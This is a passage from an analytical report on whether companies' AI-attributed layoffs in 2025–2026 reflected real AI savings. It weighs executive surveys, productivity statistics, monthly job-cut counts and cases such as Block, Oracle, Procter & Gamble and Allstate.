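- So most of the layoffs blamed on AI had other causes.

The surveys directly support only the claim that most companies had gained little from AI. Even that claim needs careful wording, because 44% of the chief executives PwC surveyed reported higher revenue or lower costs from AI. The further conclusion that AI did not cause the layoffs depends on assumptions the surveys did not test.

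### Were the companies that blamed AI typical?

Companies that announce AI layoffs may get different returns from AI than the average company, just as violinists in an orchestra differ from most people because they were chosen for their playing. How much the companies' returns differ from the average depends on how much more likely a company is to announce such layoffs if AI really saves it money.

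An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 26% of chief executives reported lower costs from AI. Suppose that all these savings are real, and that a company with savings is k times as likely as one without them to announce AI-attributed job cuts. Out of 10,000 companies, 2,600 have savings and 7,400 do not. If 1% of the companies without savings announce such cuts, the results are:

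| k | Announcing companies with savings | Announcing companies without savings | Share with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 74 | 26% |
| 3 | 78 | 74 | 51% |
| 10 | 260 | 74 | 78% |

The 1% is invented, but changing it would not affect the shares in the last column. Companies with real savings become the majority once k passes about 2.85. PwC's results don't give a value for k, so a commentator who draws a conclusion about the layoffs from the weak average alone is in effect assuming that k is 1.

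Other research offers only limited and mixed evidence about k. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used US Census Bureau data and found that AI-related job reductions were rare, at 2%. But employment tended to decline at firms that had built AI into their business functions or invested in it operationally. After accounting for those factors, the paper found no such link with individual workers' use of AI. If the firms with AI built into their operations are also the ones saving money, k is probably above 1.

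On the other hand, companies that benefit from AI may have less reason to cut jobs. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports that American firms' gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, found that entry-level headcount rose 12% at the companies that adopted AI most heavily. These companies were already larger and growing faster than others, so AI may not explain the hiring.

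Davenport and Srinivasan's survey even suggests a k below 1. In that survey, 21% of executives reported large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% reported large cuts because of AI in use. AI in use therefore accounted for about 9% of the companies with large cuts. With a starting point of 26%, this gives a k of roughly 0.3. The estimate is crude because a company already saving money with AI may still cut more staff in anticipation of further savings.

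#### Company size

The best-known layoffs were at very large companies, but PwC mostly surveyed smaller ones and counted every chief executive within a country equally. Large companies are also more likely to use AI. Bonney and colleagues estimated that 18% of American firms used it, or 32% when weighted by employment. These differences are a good reason not to apply PwC's 56% to Amazon or HP.

The objection that weak average returns reflect small businesses is weaker for the four-country survey, which weighted its American, British and German answers by employment. According to TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. In the American survey, firms employing 9% of workers reported that AI had affected their productivity. Even if all of those firms had at least 250 employees, they would employ only 16% of the workers at firms of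 that size, provided the sample resembles the country. The other 84% would work at firms that had seen no effect, so the weak result is not limited to small businesses.

But a firm with 250 employees is still very different from one with 1.5 million. A sample of about 1,000 American firms can include only a few very large ones, and the published results don't show whether any of the employers that blamed AI for layoffs took part.

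### Savings that come from the layoffs themselves

Suppose a publisher dismisses 50 editors who each cost $80,000 a year, says that AI made this possible, and asks the remaining editors to work faster. Its costs fall by $4 million a year. If PwC then asks whether AI has changed the company's costs, a chief executive who believes the announcement will say that AI lowered them, even though AI has not done any of the editors' work.

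The 26% may therefore overstate real savings from AI. In PwC's previous survey, 13% of chief executives said generative AI had reduced their headcount, which gives a rough idea of how large the overstatement could be. In an extreme case, a similar share of companies in the new survey would have saved money only by dismissing people, while AI did none of the work. The share with real savings would then be 13%, and the shares in the table would fall to 13%, 31% and 60%.

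This problem is probably worst among the companies that announced AI layoffs, because they have the strongest reason to credit AI with any savings. Even if most of them reported savings from AI, that would not prove that AI had replaced anyone.

Sales per employee, the four-country survey's measure of productivity, has a similar weakness. It rises after any layoff that leaves sales unchanged, whether software took over the work or the remaining staff worked longer hours. The economists asked executives for only the part of the change that AI had caused, but an executive who attributed the layoff to AI will probably attribute the productivity gain to it too.

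If the executives' answers are unreliable, real savings may be even rarer than PwC's figure suggests, which critics of the layoffs could welcome. But the figure can also understate how many companies have replaced people with AI, because it leaves out those where the AI costs more than the workers' wages did. The less reliable the answers are, the less useful they are for judging the layoffs in either direction.

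### Why "no effect at nine in ten firms" leaves room for real job losses

In the four-country survey, American firms employing 11% of workers reported that AI had affected their employment over the past three years. If the survey represents the whole American workforce of about 160 million, those firms employ between 17 and 18 million people. Even if AI caused all 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to it in 2025, and all of them were at those firms, the cuts would equal about 0.3% of their staff. Firms employing the other 89% of workers could truthfully report no effect even if AI had displaced tens of thousands of people elsewhere.

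The survey is even compatible with more job losses than employers had announced. Yotzov and colleagues put the average effect of AI on American employment at −0.09% over three years, which would be about 144,000 jobs. That is more than two and a half times the AI-attributed cuts of 2025. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with all the layoffs that commentators doubted when they cited the survey as evidence that AI had not affected jobs.

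Even when the monthly number of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose, it remained small relative to the workforce. In May 2026 it was 38,579, according to CME Group, or about 0.02% of American workers.

Research on individual workplaces shows the same contrast between strong local effects and weak averages. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found large productivity gains from generative AI among customer-support staff at a big software firm. They also cite a Danish study that found AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment by 2024. These findings can both be true because few people work in customer support. The plainest claim that AI had replaced staff came from Salesforce, and it was about customer support.

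Because the scale is small, the survey results are consistent with the employers' claims. But like the Yale study's results, they would look the same whether AI had caused all of the announced cuts or none of them.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

A technology can be useful and still do little for company results for years. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1999) reviewed economists' explanations for why this happened with computers. One was that computers made up a fairly small share of GDP and of the equipment businesses owned.

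A similar explanation works for AI. The American employees in the four-country study used it for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI made them 25% faster during those hours, their total output would rise by about 1%. An executive could easily miss that, especially if the employees spent the saved time on something that didn't increase sales.

Spending on AI was much larger. TechInformed reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion in capital investments in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, though not all of this was for AI. Heavy investment and light use would produce weak returns even if the technology worked well.

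According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson argues that companies adopting a major technology first have to restructure their processes, train employees and build new business models. Under this theory, known as the J-curve, measured productivity falls during this phase and rises later, so its graph looks like the letter J.

For example, a company with 100 employees might sell $20 million of services a year, or $200,000 per employee. It then assigns ten of them to organise its data and train their colleagues to use AI, and sales that year fall to $19 million, or $190,000 per employee. Three years later, the same 100 people sell $23 million, or $230,000 each. The ten employees did valuable work in the year sales fell, but productivity statistics count their hours without counting trained colleagues or better-organised data as output.

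Slok was less sure that AI would follow this path. His Apollo note *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, which revived Solow's remark, raises the possibility of a J-curve and then adds "Maybe not." Rogelberg reports that Slok pointed out that a company with a new information technology in the 1980s could charge monopoly prices until competitors caught up. Today competition between the makers of large language models pushes prices down. The gains therefore depend on how other companies use the models.

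The J-curve weakens the claim that a company would already have seen gains if AI were doing the work. In the early phase, AI may have taken over some jobs while the cost of installing it hides the savings. But a company reorganising itself around AI needs experienced people to do it, so this is an odd time to dismiss them. Also, for the first few years, a technology that will never pay off looks the same as one at the bottom of a J-curve.

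### Did the gains arrive in 2025?

Brynjolfsson thought that American companies were already leaving the early phase and entering a "harvest phase". He based this on an estimate that productivity rose 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

The estimate relied on a revised official jobs report, which lowered the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In 2024, the number was 1.46 million. Brynjolfsson warned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

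Brynjolfsson had a personal stake in the question because he had bet on faster productivity growth in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post in the newsletter geekway. The post gives the growth rate at issue as an average of 1.8% a year.

Official figures for 2025 were lower than the estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first figures in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) in early March, Trading Economics reported a revision later that month, and the bureau revised the figures again in November.

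| Published in 2026 | Productivity growth in 2025 | Productivity growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| February (Brynjolfsson's estimate) | 2.7% | not given |
| 5 March | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 24 March | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 November | 2.3% | 3.2% |

These official figures compare one year's average with the previous year's. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the first official estimate was 2.8%, very close to Brynjolfsson's. In its later March release, the Bureau lowered this to 2.5% after cutting its estimate of fourth-quarter output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%. Brynjolfsson's number was therefore reasonable when it appeared but probably somewhat too high.

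The 2024 figure is a bigger problem for the idea of a harvest, because productivity grew faster that year than in 2025, although fewer companies were using AI. Haver Analytics calculated that productivity growth averaged 2.4% over the eight quarters to the end of 2025, compared with at most 2.0% in the decade before the pandemic. But growth since the end of 2019 averaged 2.2% a year, the same as the average since 1947, so it had returned to its long-run rate. The improvement also began too early for AI to explain all of it.

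Rogelberg cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report that found 1.9% "excess" cumulative productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That is about eight times the growth that American executives credited to AI over roughly the same period. The executives may have overlooked some of AI's effects, but they would have had to overlook most of them for AI to be the main cause of the excess growth.

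Investment in AI can also raise output without replacing office workers. Slok (2026) says in *AI and Financial Stability* that AI-driven investment largely explains why the US economy was growing faster than others. Building a data centre adds to GDP before any company uses it to automate a job.

Evidence from a single industry is more useful here than the national average. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics observed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown thought pandemic overhiring probably explained the industry's earlier job cuts. But because companies kept cutting jobs while business boomed, Brown concluded that AI was making "a large contribution" to productivity growth, as Ma reports. That is plausible for an industry that adopted AI early, but a company that takes several years to correct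 its overhiring would produce the same figures, because dismissing unneeded workers also raises output per worker.

### What weak returns imply for each kind of job cut

The argument's last step is mistaken because AI can lead to a layoff without doing the work. Some employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later or because they want to spend the money on AI. A weak return is evidence only against the claim that AI already does the work, and even that claim could be true if the cost of installing or running the AI used up the savings.

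HP expected its savings by the end of its 2028 financial year, so a survey about the 12 months to autumn 2025 could not show whether its plan would work. Pinterest said it was moving resources to AI teams, and a company doing that should expect its AI costs to rise before its revenue does.

The four-country survey helps to explain why employers might cut jobs in anticipation of AI. The same executives who had seen almost no effect from AI expected it to reduce employment at their firms over the next three years. An executive who expects that may decide to start cutting jobs early.

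Weak average returns do suggest that cutting staff in expectation of savings from AI is risky. An insurer that dismisses claims handlers for this reason is counting on joining the 26% of companies in PwC's survey that had lowered their costs with AI. If its software then fails, critics can reasonably call the cut premature, and even AI-washing. But AI would still be part of the cause, because the insurer would have kept the staff if it had not expected the software to work.

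When an employer claims that AI already does the work, weak returns at other companies are a reason to ask for evidence. Salesforce provided some, and its figures for customer conversations, satisfaction and support costs are far more informative about its layoffs than the 56% from PwC's survey.

### What the surveys can establish alone

The surveys are good evidence that AI had not replaced workers across most of the economy by the end of 2025. If it had, many more executives would have noticed a change in their staff numbers, even if the cost of AI had cancelled out the savings. An employer who says AI has already taken over a large share of its work is therefore making an unusual claim, and investors and employees have good reason to ask for proof.

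The surveys can't show which employers were telling the truth, or even whether most of them were. Finding out would require a company's records of how much work AI handles without help, what it costs to run, and whether the company later rehires people or moves the work to contractors.

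## AI becomes a leading stated reason for job cuts, late February to December 2026

On 26 February 2026, the financial technology company Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it was cutting nearly half its staff. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), co-founder and chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and gave AI as the main reason. From March to July, AI was the reason US employers cited most often for job cuts.

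### Block

Dorsey's "core thesis" in Block's letter was that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He wrote that Block was already seeing this internally, and that a much smaller team "using the tools we're building" could do more and do it better. He said the tools were improving faster every week, and that he would rather make the change on the company's own terms than be forced into it later.

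This is partly a claim that AI already does some of the work, but much of it is a prediction, because Block was still building the tools. Dorsey also said the cuts were partly a reaction to overhiring during the pandemic (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Neither Angelo nor Kurtenbach (2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*) reports how much work AI had taken over, whereas Salesforce had at least given a figure for customer conversations. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell how many of the 4,000 jobs were cut for each reason.

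Block cut the jobs even though its fourth-quarter gross profit had risen 24% on the year before, to $2.87 billion, and Dorsey wrote that the company was not in trouble. But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several smaller rounds. It had also invested heavily in AI, including its own tool, Goose. A company with too many staff and a disappointing share price has reasons to cut jobs even without AI.

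Block's shares closed at $54.53 on the Thursday, reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading and were up nearly 18% on the Friday. Investors learned of the layoffs and the profit growth at the same time, so the jump doesn't show how much they valued either one. They would also welcome a smaller payroll regardless of who or what did the work. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost Block $200,000 a year (an assumption), eliminating them would save $800 million a year, or about 7% of annual gross profit at the fourth-quarter rate.

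The layoffs will also make Block look more productive, even if AI has taken over none of the work. If gross profit stays the same, gross profit per employee will rise by two-thirds, from about $287,000 a quarter to about $478,000.

By 1 March, Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) had described "deep cynicism" about companies that presented ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management was less sceptical of the announcement. He told clients that they now had "a public case study" and that Block, unlike other large employers, had not played down the role of AI. Dorsey's openness makes his claim about AI easier to test later, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

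Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave a better reason to take Dorsey seriously. He told Angelo that AI's effects on jobs had been ambiguous in 2025 but that its capabilities had "advanced rapidly in the past few months". If so, the surveys were already out of date as a guide to what AI could do at Block, because PwC had finished its fieldwork in early November and the American executives in the four-country survey had also answered that month.

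Korinek also thought that competition might push other companies to follow once a few had started. Dorsey went further and predicted that within a year most companies would reach the same conclusion and make "similar structural changes". That year ends in February 2027, but by the end of November there was little sign of such changes. If companies employing half of the roughly 160 million American workers reduced their staff by 1%, they would cut 800,000 jobs, which is more than US employers announced from January to November for all reasons combined.

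Most other companies that cited AI did not see their shares jump as Block's did. A Financial Times analysis reprinted in The Irish Times (2026) found that fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in the previous year lifted the company's share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days after an announcement, companies that had cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Many of them were software companies whose shares had already fallen in a sell-off driven by fear of AI, so the layoffs may not have caused the poor performance.

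### Cuts that free money for AI

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026. The Financial Times article attributes the cuts to increased investment in AI. Assuming the same $200,000 per job, the cuts would free up about $4.2 billion a year.

One laid-off strategist, whom the article calls Lindsay, said Oracle had pressured staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. Lindsay was in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not respond to the newspaper, so this is one side's account. Both explanations could be true, since a company can cut staff this year to pay for AI that it hopes will do their work next year.

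Meta's cuts are easier to classify because the company wanted less of the work done, rather than wanting AI to do it. In January it eliminated about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division, which builds virtual worlds, and redirected the money towards AI devices. The software company Atlassian said in March that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment ...". Autodesk, which makes design software, also said it was moving investment to AI when it cut 1,000 jobs in January, mostly in sales.

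Andy Challenger was describing cuts like these when he said in the April report that the money for the roles was being replaced, whether or not AI was replacing the roles. For example, a software company might spend $50 million a year on salaries and $10 million on AI. If it raises its AI budget to $15 million without increasing total spending, salaries have to fall by $5 million. At $125,000 a job, 40 people lose their jobs, even if the AI does none of their work. The company either drops that work or gives it to their colleagues. In that case, spending on AI caused the layoffs, but they aren't evidence of what AI can do.

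Challenger's remark best fits the technology industry, which builds AI and buys a lot of it. Technology companies announced 33,361 of the 83,387 cuts in April, or 40%, according to CME Group. The Challenger count can't show how many companies spent the savings on AI.

### The monthly count

The table shows the Challenger count for each month of 2026. The AI figures for February and September come from subtracting other months from running totals. The running total used for February is the 49,135 cuts through April reported in The Independent's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts* (2026).

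| Month | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
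| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Employers made 71% of the year's AI-attributed cuts from March through July. If the February figure includes Block's 4,000 cuts, they account for about 85% of it.

Employers attributed 160% more job cuts to AI through November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Those cuts made up two-thirds of the 214,218 attributed to AI since tracking began in 2023.

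AI probably did not stay the leading reason for the year as a whole. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) counted 116,175 cuts attributed to AI through August, against 105,335 for market and economic conditions. But market and economic conditions then led in each of the next three months, with 25,107 cuts in November alone. They needed just under 12,000 more from September and October combined to overtake AI, and they very likely reached that number, since they were the top reason in both months.

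#### Fewer cuts overall

While AI-attributed cuts rose, total announced cuts fell by 41% from the 1,170,821 announced in the first 11 months of 2025. Much of the drop came from the end of mass federal government cuts. Government cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, according to Blumenfeld. That implies roughly 297,000 in the same months of 2025, so cuts outside government fell by about 23%.

Excluding AI-attributed cuts, job cuts outside government fell even more, by about 35%. If AI had been adding layoffs to an otherwise normal year, the total should have risen. Employers may have relabelled cuts they would once have blamed on restructuring or costs. Relabelling could explain the whole rise of about 88,000 in AI-attributed cuts, but less than a third of the fall of nearly 300,000 in other cuts outside government. The rest of that fall would have to be a real decline in announced cuts. AI could still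 have caused new layoffs at some companies while others needed fewer.

In early March, a week after Block's announcement, Andy Challenger said AI was "the big story" among the pressures on technology companies, but that advertising was also slowing and both staff and funding cost more (later updates to Taborda (2025), *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*). An employer facing all these pressures can truthfully give any of them as its reason for cutting jobs.

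### Executives deny direct replacement

In August several executives began to deny that AI was directly replacing the people they were laying off, but said it was changing skills, operations or how people work. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) describes a review of their statements by the news site Axios. The executives were Kruti Patel Goyal, chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy; Jack Conte, chief executive of the membership platform Patreon; and Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of personnel.

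Etsy told employees in a letter of 5 August that AI was not the driver of its job cuts, but it also called AI a force changing how it develops products and which skills it needs. The company cut about 220 jobs, mostly in product and engineering, after redesigning roles and assessing whether each employee met the new requirements. If AI changed those requirements, it contributed to the job losses even though no software took over anyone's job.

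Coleman's denial also doesn't rule out a cut to fund AI spending. Microsoft was among the technology companies with very large capital investments, so saving on salaries to help pay for them is a possible motive. But Quasa's account doesn't show that Microsoft gave this as a reason.

Quasa suggests that executives were trying to satisfy both investors and workers. Investors want to see savings from expensive AI, but employees and job applicants may take claims of savings as a sign that management plans to cut jobs. Talking about redesigned roles lets a company keep promoting AI to investors without telling staff that software has made them unnecessary.

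In the Challenger count for the same month, August, AI-attributed cuts fell by more than two-thirds while total cuts rose by 58%. Restructuring became the leading reason, with 16,173 cuts. This would be consistent with employers starting to describe AI-related cuts as reorganisations, but the mix of industries cutting jobs also changed that month. Food producers announced 7,982 cuts, nearly a third of them at the meat company Tyson, which was short of cattle. Telecommunications companies announced 4,113, most of them in a single restructuring.

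The September figures are better evidence that technology companies had stopped mentioning AI as often. In July they announced 9,867 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), and employers in all industries attributed 10,970 cuts to AI. In September technology companies announced slightly more cuts, 10,799, according to Taborda's *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026), but employers in all industries attributed only 3,961 to AI. At least 6,800 of the technology cuts therefore had some other stated reason. The count doesn't show whether the companies had become warier of blaming AI or these cuts had different causes.

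The denials are no more reliable than the earlier claims. Executives may have had a motive to exaggerate AI's role in March, when investors had just rewarded Block, and to minimise it in August, when employees were worried.

### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

Job cuts that employers attributed to AI jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger said that consumer product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, the most on record and slightly more than the 5,459 they announced in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

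Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, probably accounts for most of the first figure. It cited AI as one reason for its plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. If all the Ohio cuts were Procter & Gamble's, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed them to AI, all other US employers together announced only about 5,200 AI-attributed cuts that month. That would be a modest increase on August and September, and the apparent spread of AI layoffs to new industries would depend heavily on one company.

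Procter & Gamble's plan is also based largely on expectations of what the technology will do. The company has about four years to carry it out, and can see how well the technology works before deciding whether to cut 20% or 30%. The AI label may cover a good deal of ordinary automation, which has little to do with the chatbots and AI agents in most of the debate. Product supply includes factories and warehouses, where companies have installed robots for decades, and Andy Challenger spoke of "AI and automation" together.

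Allstate, an insurer based in Illinois, cited AI as one factor in its job cuts. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* that the company plans to reduce its staff under an AI efficiency programme. AI could plausibly take over insurance work, since much of it consists of reading documents and answering customers. But the efficiency gains are still a forecast, and citing AI as "one factor" doesn't establish how many of the jobs would have been cut anyway.

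Neither of these two companies sells AI, so unlike Salesforce, they had no AI product to advertise by dismissing people. This weakens advertising as an explanation for AI layoffs, but the companies could still have wanted to impress investors.

### The official labour data

The job cuts that employers attributed to AI affected about 0.09% of American workers, which, as in 2025, was too few to change the national statistics much. The official data are therefore more useful for checking whether AI was displacing far more people than employers had announced.

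The Financial Times article reports that layoffs in the United States and Britain were not unusually high, and that first-time applications for US unemployment benefits fell in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969. The low number of applications is strong evidence against a hidden wave of layoffs, because the applicants are people who have just lost their jobs. It is less informative about contractors, who often can't claim benefits, and about young people whom companies never hired.

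The labour market looked weaker by November. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the past year. Low unemployment is therefore less reassuring than usual, since people who lose a job and stop looking for another don't count as unemployed.

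The November job losses by industry aren't evidence of AI layoffs either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to heavy investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to slow hiring. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, argued that the economy was close to full employment and that companies couldn't find enough people to hire.

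The information sector, which includes media and many technology companies, is the most likely place to find an effect. It was losing about 8,000 jobs a month, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026), but average hourly pay there was 5.2% higher in August than a year earlier. Pay should have grown more slowly if AI had made these workers less valuable, but the average also rises when companies dismiss junior staff and keep senior ones, which would match Brynjolfsson's findings about early-career workers.

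The Financial Times article summarises a Yale Budget Lab analysis of the same sector. Layoffs there had been rising since December 2025, but the researchers could not link the rise directly to AI. They also found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between industries exposed to AI and other occupations. This is a better test than the lab's earlier study of the national mix of occupations, because a change in one industry is much easier to see. Overhiring, a shift of money to AI and automation could each explain the rise.

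Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that some people claimed AI was replacing workers "en masse" but that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her statement does not rule out that AI took over some of the jobs in the Challenger count.

Productivity growth should speed up if companies are automating large numbers of jobs. In January, Oxford Economics saw no such acceleration and called the evidence of AI-driven job losses "patchy", according to The Irish Times. Most of the year's AI-attributed cuts came later, but they were too few to noticeably affect national productivity.

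AI's effect on hiring may have been larger than its effect on layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was "enabling a lot of the hiring decline", because people could do a little more and companies had managed with fewer hires. She did not find the big layoff announcements very credible. Job postings on the job site Indeed were 2.8% lower in July than a year earlier in the United States and 12.6% lower in Britain, though high interest rates and weak demand can also reduce hiring.

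In the Challenger count, however, employers' hiring plans through August rose 37% from a year earlier, to 119,825 jobs. Andy Challenger cited a similar rise in July as a sign that AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it", but by August he said that companies did not seem to be filling the planned jobs quickly.

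## Later surveys and studies of companies that cut staff, March to autumn 2026

The February argument relied on the assumption that a company whose AI was replacing workers would also be earning a return on it. From March onwards, researchers published more direct evidence on whether this was true, including a comparison of returns at large companies that had cut staff. Much of this evidence comes from survey answers given in 2025, so it describes an earlier stage of AI use than its publication dates suggest.

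### What finance chiefs credited to AI

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, between 11 November 2025 and mid-January 2026. They published the results in March and a revision, based on 734 responses, in May. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Average expected spending was $8.3 million because the sample included a few very large companies.

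The team measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. It asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. It also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue. A firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer employees therefore has an implied productivity gain of 1.5%.

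| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| As executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay. Employees may finish tasks faster while spending much of their time learning and experimenting, and better products take time to raise sales. The gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same size as the implied gain they expected in 2026, which is what a one-year delay would produce.

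Optimism would produce the same numbers, because an executive who overrates AI's effect on productivity this year may also overrate its effect on revenue next year. The implied gain, which the team treats as the more conservative figure, isn't an independent measurement either, because the same executives estimated how much of their revenue came from AI.

The answers also seem to depend heavily on the wording. American executives in the four-country survey, which the Atlanta Fed ran at about the same time, credited AI with raising sales per employee by only 0.24% over three years. Finance chiefs in this survey perceived a gain of nearly 2% in a single year, more than seven times as large. Baslandze and colleagues say the two surveys' results are broadly consistent, and both do show small effects so far, but neither can establish which figure is closer to the truth.

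#### Which uses of AI went with higher productivity

The team asked firms that had invested in AI why they did. It then compared firms that rated a motive very or extremely important with firms in the same broad sector that didn't. The table gives the difference in implied productivity growth for four of the eight motives.

| Motive for investing in AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
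| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Production efficiency | −0.2 points | +1.0 points |
| Reducing labour costs | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |

The differences for products and customers are statistically significant in both years, while the difference for production efficiency is significant only in 2026. Firms that invested in AI mainly to save on staff did not report clearly higher productivity than other firms that invested in AI. This weakens the assumption that companies usually gain from AI by replacing workers.

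The comparison doesn't show that cutting labour costs fails. The estimate for 2025 has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the true difference could be from about −0.6 to +1.0 points, a range that includes the figure for product development. Motives and sectors together explain only 6% of the variation between firms in 2025. The comparison also groups firms by what they wanted from AI, and some that wanted to save on staff may not have dismissed anyone yet.

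#### Why large firms expected cuts and small ones didn't

Finance chiefs reported that AI had hardly changed employment at firms of any size in 2025. For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of 0.7%, while smaller firms expected a rise of about 0.1%.

Large and smaller firms both expected AI to raise their revenue by about 1.8% in 2026. The team's method implies a productivity gain of about 2.5% for large firms and about 1.7% for smaller ones. Almost all of the difference comes from expected job losses, so a large company could report a bigger productivity gain from AI than a small one without a bigger increase in sales.

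This is partly because of what firms use AI for. Employment declines were more common at firms that emphasised efficiency and labour costs, and cost reduction mattered more at large firms. The link between productivity and reaching customers came mainly from small firms. Size probably matters too. If software can do a tenth of a bookkeeper's work, a firm with one bookkeeper still needs that person, but a firm with 300 bookkeepers could manage with 270.

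The finance chiefs expected job losses to fall mostly on routine office work. When they described in their own words which roles AI would replace or enhance, they mentioned replacement twice as often as enhancement for office and administrative support, but mentioned enhancement more often for computing jobs. This casts some doubt on one test of AI-washing from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which argued that AI-driven cuts at Snap should have fallen mainly on programmers.

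Weighted to represent the American economy, the forecasts imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for three-quarters of the total. The intervals for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, include zero.

The forecast is three and a half times the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November, but it is a net change that includes vacancies left unfilled. Like the four-country survey's estimates, it is consistent with the announced cuts being real. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, summarise the near-term effect as "reallocation, not mass layoffs". That fairly describes the economy-wide total, but a clerk dismissed by a bank may not be able to take a technical job at a small firm.

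The confidence interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for executives misjudging a technology that most of them had only begun to use, or for jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

### Why surveys disagree about how many companies are cutting jobs

The accounting firm KPMG found much less interest in cutting staff. Only 9% of American chief executives planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring and 36% expected no change. KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of companies with revenue above $500 million between 26 January and 17 February, while commentators were debating AI-washing.

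The survey had so few respondents that the 9% could easily have been 5% or 16%. It closed nine days before Block announced its cuts, and before AI became the most common reason for job cuts in the Challenger count. Chief executives who answered "no" in early February may have changed their minds by May.

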